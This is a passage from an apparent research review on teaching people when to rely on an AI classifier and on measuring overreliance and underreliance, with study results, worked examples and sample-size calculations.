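These principles can conflict. A rare failure may be serious enough to deserve a lesson but too complicated to describe simply. The researchers derived the principles from earlier work and used them to write their own descriptions. They didn't test the principles separately, so their experiments don't show which one should take priority.

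### How far people stretch one example

A lesson about one region can also change how people use the AI elsewhere. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

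For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. To find pairs that did change people's minds, the researchers trained a model on the judgments and used its predictions to choose later pairs. On 10,000 random pairs, the final model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% after seeing a right one. Both figures are probably too high, since the training data included many pairs likely to change people's minds. But participants' judgments also showed that wrong answers had more influence than right ones.

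The effect also depended on how hard the questions seemed. A right answer to an easy question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected of the AI on a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to. So if a tutorial shows the AI failing on something easy, users may conclude that it can't do anything harder.

People also generalise too far from successes. Participants who saw a model correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2 got the economics question right and the arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football team, then failed on an almost identical problem.

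These judgments are fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that didn't, the best model Vafa and colleagues trained would rank them correctly about 81% of the time. A designer could use a similar model to help identify teaching examples that people are likely to overgeneralize from. However, participants saw only one answer at a time, so the study doesn't show how people combine the lessons of a whole tutorial.

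Experience with a whole task may affect users' expectations of an AI on other tasks more than a single answer does. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used controlled simulations in which an AI helped with several tasks in turn. When users' estimate of the AI's reliability was 10 points higher after one task, they expected it to be about 3 to 4 points more reliable on the next, even if the tasks were unrelated.

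If beliefs spread in the same way between regions of one task, even an accurate lesson could easily backfire. Suppose a user believes that the traffic-light AI is right 80% of the time everywhere, and a lesson lowers this to 35% for night scenes on wet roads. The user's estimate for all other scenes would then drop to between 62% and 67%. Because the user is right 70% of the time, they would stop deferring there too, and team accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%.

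### Failures and successes

This is a good reason to show successes as well as failures. Seeing a success also helps users who rely on the AI too little, as the toy case showed. Both tutorials by Mozannar and colleagues included regions where the AI does well. Cabrera and colleagues described only groups where the AI did much worse than usual, but told participants that the AI was 90% accurate overall.

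A tutorial with many failures can make the AI seem worse than it is, so each lesson about a failure should give the AI's accuracy outside the region and ideally include a similar case that the AI gets right. But if a tutorial shows too many successes, people may follow the AI when it is wrong.

### Why users need feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people can work with an AI and learn nothing about its weaknesses if they don't find out the right answers.

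Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. For each participant, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers measured how often participants then adopted the model's answer.

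In the first experiment, 123 students were told the right answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students received no feedback. The third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and half of them saw a one-line hint instead of a conversation. This experiment also made the model's task harder. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model had to argue for a wrong answer. The table shows how many participants adopted the model's answer after the fifth conversation.

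| Experiment | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

People who received feedback followed the reliable model much more than the unreliable one, but without feedback, the model's reliability made no significant difference to whether people followed it. One-line hints produced the same pattern. With feedback, 25% of participants followed a hint from the reliable model and 6% followed one from the unreliable model, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

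A fourth experiment compared language models with human advisers, but all participants received feedback, so it can't show whether feedback was necessary. Participants followed a model's advice 90% of the time when it had always been right, and 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was not significant.

Feedback seems to work mainly by reducing trust that starts out high. During the first four conversations in Experiment 1, the share of participants who gave in when the always-wrong model disagreed with them fell from 56% to 35%. Without feedback in Experiment 2, participants later rated the always-right model as wrong less often than the others, so they had noticed some difference, but this didn't affect which model's advice they took.

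Feedback can also increase overreliance. In Experiment 3, a model with a perfect record led 67% of participants to give up a correct answer they had been very sure of. A tutorial that shows a long run of successes, with feedback on each, could have a similar effect.

These experiments tested whether people learn how reliable an adviser is in general, which is easier than learning which regions it fails in. The researchers had also told the model to be as persuasive as possible, even when it was wrong, and most AI tools don't work like that. Still, if people without feedback can't recognise an adviser that is always wrong, they are unlikely to discover a region where one is wrong half the time. At work, they may learn the right answer months later or never. A tutorial uses cases with known answers, so users can see the right answer immediately.

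The feedback should also distinguish whether the AI was right on one example from whether the rule usually holds. An AI will sometimes be right in a region where it usually fails, and a user who sees this may conclude that the rule is wrong. Mozannar and colleagues avoid this by teaching only with examples where the region's advice is right. Users will still meet exceptions later, so the lesson should warn them.

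### How many lessons, and whether to add reminders

The 2021 tutorial had nine lessons, and the 2023 tutorials had ten for driving and seven for exam questions. For the exam questions, the researchers found 12 regions and kept the seven with the largest gain. Neither study compared tutorials of different lengths, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

Longer tutorials take more time and give people more rules to confuse. In the 2021 study, participants who took the tutorial needed about 20 minutes, compared with 10 for those who went straight to the test. In the earlier CIFAR-10 simulation, four well-chosen examples were nearly enough. So it makes sense to teach the region that would prevent the most errors first, and stop adding regions when the next one would prevent only a few more or when users start to mix up the rules.

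Reminders during later work can make up for some forgetting. In the 2021 study, users could consult their own notes. In the 2023 study, some users had a dashboard that showed a region's advice and description beside the AI's answer whenever a case belonged to that region. Cabrera and colleagues showed a description beside the 10 cases, out of 30, that belonged to a group the AI handled poorly.

With reminders like these, users don't have to recognise the region themselves, which is often the hardest part. But each reminder takes time to read, and users may start to ignore them. In the driving study, adding the dashboard's advice to the tutorial didn't improve accuracy. A short list of rules that stays on screen is less intrusive, and a designer could reserve alerts about single cases for errors with serious consequences.

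### A specimen lesson

The following invented lesson teaches users of the traffic-light AI about night scenes on wet roads. Its accuracy figures come from the earlier sorting example, where people judged which scenes fit this description. Users have already read the card, which gives the overall accuracy of the AI and of people.

> *The screen shows a city street at night, after rain.*
>
> The AI reports no traffic light. Is there one? Choose "Yes", "No" or "Use the AI's answer".
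>
> *The user chooses.*
>
> There is a traffic light on the far side of the junction. The AI missed it.
>
> The AI often makes mistakes at night on wet roads. In 100 scenes like this, it is right about 55 times, and people who look for themselves are right about 70 times. In 100 other scenes, the AI is right about 87 times and people about 70 times.
>
> **At night on a wet road, decide for yourself. In all other scenes, use the AI's answer.**
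>
> The AI will sometimes be right at night on a wet road, so don't just choose the opposite of its answer.
>
> Here are three new scenes. For each one, would you use the AI's answer or decide for yourself?
>
> - A highway at night, with a wet road. (Decide for yourself.)
> - A city street at night, with a dry road. (Use the AI's answer.)
> - A city street in daytime, with a wet road. (Use the AI's answer.)

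The user chooses before seeing the advice in brackets, the right answer and the AI's answer for that scene. A user who makes a wrong choice repeats the lesson later with different scenes. The last two practice scenes each share one feature with the region, so they show whether the user is wrongly applying the rule to all night scenes or all wet roads.

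## Testing whether a tutorial worked

A user might repeat a lesson's rule correctly and still make no better decisions. The lesson helps only if the user learns the right rule, recognises the cases it covers, acts on it, and answers those cases better than the AI would.

The losses at each step multiply. With the traffic-light AI, someone who always defers is right 80% of the time, and someone who knows the regions perfectly is right 88.75% of the time. Suppose half of the users learn that the AI is weak at night on wet roads, while the other half keep deferring on every scene. Those who learned the rule recognise 60% of the scenes it covers, wrongly apply it to 10% of the others, and act on their judgement four times out of five. On average, users then answer alone on 24% of the scenes in region B and 4% of those in region A. By the earlier formula, team accuracy is 81.35%, so users achieve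 less than a sixth of the possible gain.

A test that recorded only team accuracy would show this small gain but not why it wasn't larger. The designer needs to know why, because a confusing rule needs a different fix from one that users understand but ignore. The test therefore needs to measure each link separately.

| Link | Measure |
|---|---|
| The user learned the right rule | Correctness of the rule the user states |
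| The user recognises which cases it covers | Failure prediction on new cases |
| The user acts on it | Rates of overreliance and underreliance |
| The user answers those cases better than the AI | The user's accuracy without the AI, compared with the AI's |
| The whole chain | Team accuracy and time per case |

### Stated rules and failure prediction

To test whether a tutorial taught users where the AI fails, the designer can ask them to write down when they would rely on it. Their answers are easy to score if the AI is simulated, as in the 2021 study by Mozannar and colleagues, because its errors are set in advance. With a real AI, the designer can compare each answer with the rule in the tutorial, but that rule may be wrong. A slower check is to have other people sort new cases using the user's answer, then see whether the AI does worse on the cases where the user would not rely on it.

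*Failure prediction* means judging, before seeing the outcome, whether the AI will get a case wrong. Stringham and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to team accuracy. Their participants read exam questions and recorded whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They did not have to answer the questions themselves.

That wording mixes up predicting whether the AI will be right with deciding whether to use it. Someone who can only guess at algebra might sensibly use an AI that is right 40% of the time, even if they expect it to fail. Asking "Will the AI get this right?" avoids the problem. Stringham and colleagues also scored the responses against the rules they had taught, so "uncertain" was the correct response when no rule applied. This scoring measures whether people can match questions to rules. The designer has to score predictions against the AI's actual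 answers to find out whether the rules help people anticipate its errors.

A single accuracy score can be misleading here. Someone who predicts that the traffic-light AI will always be right scores 80%. Someone who spots 60% of the scenes in region B and wrongly flags 10% of those in region A scores only 77.75%. But the second person catches about half of the AI's failures and wrongly doubts about 15% of its correct answers, while the first catches no failures. It's better to report the share of failures caught and the share of correct answers doubted separately.

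The designer also has to decide whether people see the AI's answer before they predict whether it is right. If they do, a skilled person can spot a wrong answer by solving the problem, without knowing anything about the AI's weaknesses. Hiding the answer prevents this but makes some regions impossible to recognise, such as night scenes where the AI reports no traffic light.

### Measuring overreliance and underreliance

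If a person gives the same answer as the AI, they may have followed it or may have reached that answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer first, then see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. They define two rates:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = CAIR / CA

relative self-reliance (RSR) = CSR / IA

CA is the number of cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and CAIR is the number of those where the person switched to the AI's answer. IA is the number of cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, and CSR is the number of those where the person kept their answer. Underreliance lowers RAIR and overreliance lowers RSR.

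Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. If a lesson prompts someone to recheck a wet night scene and correct an error they had shared with the AI, neither rate will count the correction.

In 100 typical road scenes, the AI is right on 80 and the person's first answer is right on 70. If their errors are independent, the AI is right and the person wrong in 24 scenes (CA), and the AI is wrong and the person right in 14 (IA). Different ways of using the AI then give the following rates.

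| What the person does after the first answer | RAIR | RSR | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps it | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Switches in a random half of disagreements | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Always defers | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Spots 60% of B, wrongly flags 10% of A | 85% | 51% | 83.4% |
| Knows the regions perfectly | 89% | 81% | 88.75% |

In the first three rows, the two rates add up to 100% because the person can't tell when the AI is right. A tutorial that only persuaded people to defer more would move them down these rows and could raise team accuracy by up to ten points. If people have learned something about the regions, the sum should rise above 100%. Even perfect knowledge of the regions wouldn't bring both rates to 100%, because the AI makes some errors in A and gets some cases right in B.

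People usually start with little ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten data sets with over 41,000 human decisions. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong and their own answer was right, a difference of only 14 percentage points.

That gap is easy to interpret, but it also depends on how readily people switch, since someone who almost never switches can't have a large gap. Berger and colleagues use *signal detection theory*, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general readiness to respond. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also separates the two and argues that accuracy and agreement figures can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they decide.

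Other experiments show why one overall figure isn't enough. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than feature-only explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation. If only one of the two rates had been reported, the examples would have looked like a clear success or a clear failure.

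Combining the rates into one ratio can also hide problems. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides RAIR by the rate at which people give in to wrong advice, and treats a result above 1 as good. But someone who accepts 2% of right corrections and gives in to 1% of wrong advice would get a ratio of 2 while almost never taking the AI's advice.

Researchers also use the words "overreliance" and "underreliance" for different quantities. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, measures overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the person's final answer is also wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, count only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies published in April, give formulas that divide by all initial disagreements, whether the AI was right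 or wrong. Suppose someone accepts 12 of the AI's 24 right corrections and gives up 4 of 14 right answers. The three definitions give these results:

| Definition | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | 4 of 14 (29%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Raees and Papangelis | 4 of 38 (11%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |

This person's main problem is overreliance by Johnson's definition and underreliance by the other two. Readers can't compare these figures across studies without checking the denominators.

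Asking people for a first answer makes them think about every case before they see the AI's advice, which they may not do at work. Mozannar and colleagues avoided this in 2023 by showing the AI's answer from the start and counting presses of the "Use AI" button. This method is closer to normal use, but the count leaves out people who read the AI's answer and then enter the same answer themselves. It also doesn't distinguish deferring when the AI is right from deferring when it is wrong.

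### Time per case

A tutorial can be worthwhile even if accuracy stays the same, if people work faster because they know when they can safely defer to the AI. A tutorial that takes ten minutes and saves two seconds per case makes up that time after 300 cases.

However, the time people spend on a case is a poor sign of how carefully they use the AI. Johnson had 52 people diagnose an invented disease in virtual creatures, and told some of them that the disease was life-threatening and that more of their pay was at risk. That group took longer over each case when they had the AI's help, but also overrelied on it more.

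### Failure prediction or team accuracy

Stringham and colleagues prefer failure prediction because it doesn't depend on whether users can do the task. A user may know that the AI is likely to be wrong and still use its answer because they have no better one. Team accuracy would then stay the same even though the teaching had succeeded. Predictions are also quick to collect. Every case provides information about what the user has learned, while the AI's advice can usually change the final answer only when the user and the AI disagree.

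But the tutorial is meant to improve people's decisions, and those can get worse even as people get better at predicting the AI's failures. In the earlier example where people did no better than the AI in region B, someone who caught about half of the AI's failures still had lower team accuracy than if they had always deferred to it. Failure prediction also doesn't measure whether people act on what they know, and asking for a prediction just before each decision might make them act on it more than they otherwise would. The designer can avoid this by collecting predictions after the decisions, on separate cases.

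The designer should use team accuracy to decide whether to give people the tutorial. Failure prediction is more useful for comparing drafts of the lessons. If prediction improves and team accuracy doesn't, the problem is in the last two links, and rewriting the descriptions won't help. The designer should name the main measure before collecting any data, because with half a dozen to choose from, at least one may well improve by luck.

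### Comparison groups

A tutorial combines several parts, including facts about the AI, practice, feedback and written rules. To find out which of these matter, the designer has to randomly assign people to the full tutorial or to versions with only some of these parts.

| Comparison group | What people receive | What a better result from the tutorial rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy only | The AI's overall accuracy | That one number would have been enough |
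| Random practice | As many cases as in the tutorial, chosen at random, with the same feedback | That the gain came from practice and feedback in general |
| Descriptions only | The written rules, without practice | That a one-page leaflet would have done as well |
| Other regions | The same kind of lessons, on regions from another method | That any plausible set of regions would have worked |

Every group should be told the AI's overall accuracy. Otherwise the random-practice group must infer it from a handful of cases, and a tutorial that includes the figure could do better for that reason alone. If there isn't enough money for all four groups, the first two matter most. Random practice is a strong baseline, since random examples did as well as carefully selected ones in the hotel-review tutorials by Lai, Liu and Tan.

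Mozannar and colleagues gave their control groups the human-AI card, so their study tests what the lessons add to the card. That's a harder test than comparing the tutorial with a single accuracy figure, because the card also lists accuracy by kind of case.

Their driving study also included a group whose lessons used regions from Domino. This group worked on cases and got feedback but saw no descriptions or advice. If it did worse than the group with the full tutorial, the cause could be Domino's regions or the lack of descriptions and advice. Giving both groups lessons in the same format would have separated these two possible causes.

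The designer should test all groups on new cases, in the proportions that users will meet at work. If half of the test scenes came from region B instead of a quarter, perfect knowledge of the regions would appear to add 17.5 points to team accuracy instead of 8.75. Extra cases from B help measure failure prediction, but the designer must reweight the results before calculating team accuracy.

### Retesting the same people

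Stringham and colleagues tested 20 people before and after teaching, using the same questions both times and no control group. People might have done better the second time because they had already thought about the questions or had worked out what the researchers wanted. The scoring was also a problem, because before the lessons nobody could have known that "uncertain" was the expected response to a question that no rule covered. The average score on those questions rose from zero to 63%, and at least part of that rise must have come from learning how to use the response options.

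A control group that takes both tests without the tutorial shows how much people improve anyway. If its score rises from 50% to 56% while the tutorial group's rises from 50% to 64%, the tutorial accounts for 8 of the tutorial group's 14 points. Using two sets of questions also helps, with half of each group taking one set first and half taking the other first. Nobody then sees a question twice, and any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out.

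Repeating cases is less of a problem when all the groups being compared see the repeats. Johnson's participants diagnosed the same cases twice, first alone and then with the AI, in a different order each time, and people in pilot studies hadn't noticed the repetition. Both groups did this, so repetition alone can't explain the difference between them. The design also provides the first answer needed to calculate RAIR and RSR, without making people commit to an answer just before they see the advice. But people sometimes change their minds between rounds for reasons unrelated to the AI, and the rates will wrongly count some of those changes as reliance.

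### How many people a test needs

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of people's scores and *δ* is the smallest difference the test should detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, which means that the test will detect a real difference of size *δ* four times out of five.

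In the driving study by Mozannar and colleagues, 50 people used the AI without lessons, and their average accuracy had a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. This implies a standard deviation of 1.4 × √50, or about 10 points. The study found a difference of 5.4 points between people with and without the lessons. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 53 people per group, and detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 171. A study with only 50 people per group would miss a real difference of 3 points about two times out of three.

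Realistic gains in team accuracy are small. The person who spots 60% of B and wrongly flags 10% of A gains 3.4 points over someone who always defers. The chain at the start of this section produced a gain of only 1.35 points, and a study would need about 840 people per group to detect it. A small study that finds no effect on team accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the tutorial failed.

Giving each person more cases also helps. With 20 cases and an accuracy of 80%, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about nine points, so most of the spread in the driving study probably came from luck rather than differences between people. With 40 cases each, roughly 100 people per group would be enough to detect a 3-point difference. This may be cheaper, because fewer people have to take the tutorial.

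RAIR and RSR need even more data, because each uses only some of the cases. In 20 road scenes, a typical person would have about three chances to keep a right answer when the AI gives wrong advice. A percentage based on three cases is a very rough measure of that person, so the analysis should pool decisions across people and account for each person making several of them.

### What researchers measure now

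Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance and only eight underreliance. Ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Twenty used several steps, usually asking for an answer before showing the AI's advice. The field probably measures reliance less carefully than these studies do, since the review left out studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

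The studies averaged 309 participants. Splitting that many people evenly between a tutorial group and four comparison groups would put about 62 in each, enough to detect a difference of 5 points but not 3. Twenty of the studies used lay people or crowdworkers, and many used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. This particularly limits the evidence on whether relying less on an AI improves decisions, because a radiologist who stops deferring to it can read a scan far better than a crowdworker can. Few studies tracked reliance over time, so there is also little evidence on how long a lesson lasts.

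Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI. Whether a simulation is suitable for testing a tutorial depends on how it produces errors. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, a program drew a confidence level between 50% and 95% for each question and, in the well-calibrated version, made the AI right with that probability. This suited a study of trust, but the errors were unrelated to the content of the questions, so no tutorial about regions could have helped the participants. A simulation with planted regions has the opposite bias because it guarantees there is something to learn, so the designer still has to repeat the test with the real AI.

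## Results with image and text classifiers

Tests on people have given mixed results. The best result came from a study of road images, where people who took a tutorial made about a quarter fewer errors than people who had only read about the AI's accuracy. Other studies found no overall gain, or gains on only a few kinds of case. None of them compared the decisions of people who took a tutorial with those of people who knew only the AI's true overall accuracy. The comparison groups knew more than that, could see the AI's answers instead, or had read an incorrect figure.

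### Nine lessons about a simulated AI

In the 2021 study by Mozannar and colleagues, 150 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers either answered questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or left them to a simulated AI, which was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Each worker's test had seven questions that the AI would get right and eight that it would get wrong, so a worker who left every question to the AI would have scored 46.7%.

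The researchers randomly assigned 50 workers to each of three groups. One group took the nine-lesson tutorial. Another studied 18 examples picked with LIME, the tool by Ribeiro and colleagues. These workers answered nine of the examples, wrote a rule after each, and then looked through the other nine. They didn't see the cases at a region's edge or the words with the most weight across the region. The third group had no lessons. Unlike the other two groups, they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

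The main score was *F1*, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and someone writes "physicist Marie Curie", two of their three words are correct and no reference word is missing, so the F1 is 80%.

| | Tutorial | LIME examples | No lessons, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on all questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
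| F1 when answering themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| F1 when using the AI's answer | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |

Overall, the tutorial group did no better than the group without lessons, which had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer and being able to check it against the passage. The LIME group had the same information during the test as the tutorial group, and the tutorial group scored 5.3 points higher, with a margin of about five points either way. Looking back on this study in 2023, Mozannar and colleagues described a 5% improvement, which fits the comparison with the LIME group but not the one with the group without lessons.

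The averages also show how well people chose when to defer. The AI's wrong answers scored zero, so the F1 on questions left to the AI is the share it got right. The tutorial group left about 8.3 of the 15 questions to the AI, which was right on 4.2 of them. They therefore deferred on 60% of the questions the AI would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong.

| Group | Deferred when the AI was right | Deferred when the AI was wrong |
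|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 60% | 51% |
| Tutorial, wrote the right rules | 61% | 47% |
| Tutorial, wrote wrong rules | 63% | 55% |
| LIME examples | 47% | 44% |
| No lessons, AI's answer visible | 61% | 39% |

Someone who knew the topics perfectly would have deferred to the AI on 100% of the questions it would get right and 0% of those it would get wrong. The tutorial group fell far short of this, even though the AI's errors followed the simplest possible pattern. People who had written the right rules, and could read them on screen during the test, still deferred on nearly half of the questions the AI would get wrong. They seem to have struggled mainly to recognise the topics or act on the rules.

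When people answered for themselves, the tutorial group scored 67.6, against 57.6 for people without lessons. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the tutorial taught people when to answer alone but not when to defer. Part of this contrast may come from how people used the button, though. They suggest that people who could see the AI's answer sometimes pressed the button to save typing when they had already reached the same answer. That would add correct answers to the questions they "left to the AI" and remove some of their easiest successes from the questions they answered themselves, so both differences could appear without any teaching.

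The LIME group couldn't use the button in this way, and its members scored only 56.9 when they answered for themselves, so the tutorial probably had some effect. But the tutorial group also left more questions to the AI. If those were the questions they found hardest, their average on the rest would rise. They could have chosen those questions by knowing their own weaknesses, without learning much about the AI's.

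### Who learned the right rules

In the tutorial group, 25 of the 50 people wrote the right rules, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Of the other 25 in the tutorial group, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. People with the right rules scored 62.8 overall, and those with the wrong rules scored 53.5.

This gap of 9.3 points could reflect how carefully people read rather than the benefit of learning the lesson, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to learn it. A careful reader is more likely to notice that an example is about plants and to find the answer in a passage, and so would score higher even if the rules were useless.

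The detailed scores support this explanation. On questions they answered themselves, people with the right rules scored 73.9 and people with wrong rules scored 60.6. On questions they left to the AI, the two groups scored 53.4 and 50.0. Most of the advantage therefore came from the questions people answered themselves. If people with the right rules had scored only 60.6 on those questions, their overall lead would have shrunk to about three points.

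The LIME group showed a similar pattern. People with the right rules scored 70.0 on their own answers, against 53.7 for the rest, but did slightly worse on the questions they left to the AI (44.6 against 49.9). The figures are rough because one of these subgroups had only 14 people, but they provide no evidence that knowing the rules made people better at deferring.

Knowing the rules could also have helped people by leading them to keep questions they could answer. To separate this from reading skill, the researchers would have needed to test everyone on similar passages before the lessons, so they could compare people with equal scores. But they didn't measure how well people did entirely alone.

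Because no group answered the questions without the AI, we also can't compare the tutorial with telling people the AI's accuracy. Someone told that this AI would get 47% of the questions right might sensibly have answered all of them without it, but we don't know whether they would have scored above or below 58.2.

Mozannar and colleagues report that the seven hand-picked examples in the 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues made crowdworkers better at detecting the AI's failures. This improvement in failure prediction may not lead to better decisions, since the results of the 2021 study show that people can know a rule and still not follow it.

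### Ten lessons about a real AI

Mozannar and colleagues used a real AI in their 2023 driving study. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and put 50 in each group. Everyone who worked with the AI read the human-AI card first.

| Help | Accuracy | Use of the "Use AI" button | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | – | 5.4 |
| AI and card | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 |
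| AI, card and tutorial | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| AI, card and lessons on Domino's regions | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| AI, card and recommendations | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 |
| AI, card, tutorial and recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 |

People who took the tutorial were right 5.4 percentage points more often than those who had only the card. The difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons (adjusted p = 0.042). Tutorial takers were also nearly two seconds faster per image.

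This is the best evidence that a tutorial can help people more than telling them the AI's accuracy, because the comparison group saw a card listing the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image as well as overall. Someone who relied only on the card's overall figures (78% for the AI and 72% for people) would always have deferred to the AI and scored 79.0%, the AI's accuracy in the test. The tutorial group scored 3.6 points higher than that.

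The card understated people's accuracy, however. Those who worked without the AI were right 78.5% of the time, about as often as the AI. Part of the discrepancy comes from the attention checks, which were sharp images that made up about three in every 20 and counted towards the scores. If people were right on 72% of the blurred images and on every sharp one, they would have scored about 76%. Because their true accuracy was so close to the AI's, people had little reason to prefer either themselves or the AI overall, which left plenty of room for lessons about when to use each.

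### What may have caused the gain

The gain is surprisingly large for lessons with such vague descriptions. In the offline test of IntegrAI on road images, a simulated person who perfectly followed the advice for ten regions was right 82.2% of the time, while real people scored 82.6%. This is only a rough comparison, because the simulated person was equally accurate on all kinds of images, and advice may help real people more because they have strengths and weaknesses. Still, it would be surprising if people had applied these rules as well as a computer could.

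The use of the button also raises doubts about what caused the gain. The tutorial group pressed it on nine more images in every hundred. For those extra presses to explain the whole gain, people would have to be wrong on their own, and the AI right, on at least six of the nine. Yet people working alone were wrong on only about 22 images in a hundred. The tutorial group might have used the AI on better-chosen images, typed in its answer without pressing the button, or become better at finding traffic lights.

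Practice could explain both the higher accuracy and the faster decisions. The group with Domino's regions partly tests this, because it got practice and feedback but no rules. It scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the card group's score. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the main tutorial's gain did not come only from familiarity with the task.

But they didn't test whether the two tutorials differed, and the evidence for a difference is weak. The gap between them is 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9. If the tutorials were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. Lessons without any rules gained 3.2 of the 5.4 points, so practice and feedback may well account for more than half of the benefit.

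The two main groups also differed in what some people had done before the round used in the comparison. People in the card group worked both with and without the AI, in random order, so some had already done a round with no AI. People in the tutorial group had the AI throughout but worked both with and without recommendations, and some had already done a round with them. This probably matters less than the lessons, but it is another difference between the groups besides the tutorial.

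Afterwards, the researchers asked people how they had decided when to use the AI, and used a language model to summarise the replies. People in the tutorial group mostly said they used it when they were unsure, when visibility was poor or when objects were far away. Some also mentioned the type of road or the presence of cars, which they may have learned from the lessons. The researchers call this analysis informal. If the summary is accurate, many people had learned to ask for help with unclear images, which is sensible but doesn't require knowing about regions.

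Repeating the experiment with a random-practice group would help settle the matter. Given the spread of scores in this study, reliably testing a 2.2-point gap would require over 300 people per group, or fewer if each person judged more images. Repeating it on other tasks would also be useful, since the same method made no difference on exam questions answered by a language model.

### Advice shown beside the case

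In the driving study, people who had the card and the dashboard's recommendations but no tutorial scored 81.4%. This was 4.2 points higher than with the card alone, but the difference was not significant after correction (adjusted p = 0.206). Their score was 1.2 points lower than with the tutorial, with a standard error of about 2.2, so the study can't show which of the two works better.

People who took the tutorial scored lower with recommendations (79.9%) than without them (82.6%). Both scores came from the same people, and the researchers didn't report a direct test of the difference. The safest conclusion is that the recommendations had no visible benefit and slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per image.

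The figure for button use in this condition is odd. These people used the AI's answer on 66.5% of images with recommendations and on 25.5% without, but people who had recommendations and no tutorial used it on only 21.4%. Perhaps the lessons taught people to obey the recommendations, or there may have been a mistake in recording or analysing the button presses. Mozannar and colleagues give the same figure in the preprint and the published paper, so it isn't a misprint in just one version. The accuracy scores can't show which explanation is right, because people and the AI were about equally accurate and using its answers more would barely change the scores. Until someone checks the raw data, this figure is poor evidence that combining lessons with recommendations makes people depend on an AI.

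Cabrera and colleagues tested written warnings shown beside individual cases in three tasks. People judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, sorted satellite images into ten types of landscape, or sorted pictures of birds into ten species. In each task, one group had no AI, another had a simulated AI, and a third had the same AI with warnings. The researchers recruited 225 people from Mechanical Turk, 25 per group in each task, and later excluded 16.

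Each person saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of the 10 cases from two groups on which it performed poorly.

| Task | Weak group where the AI was right on 2 of 5 | Weak group where the AI was right on 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
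| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

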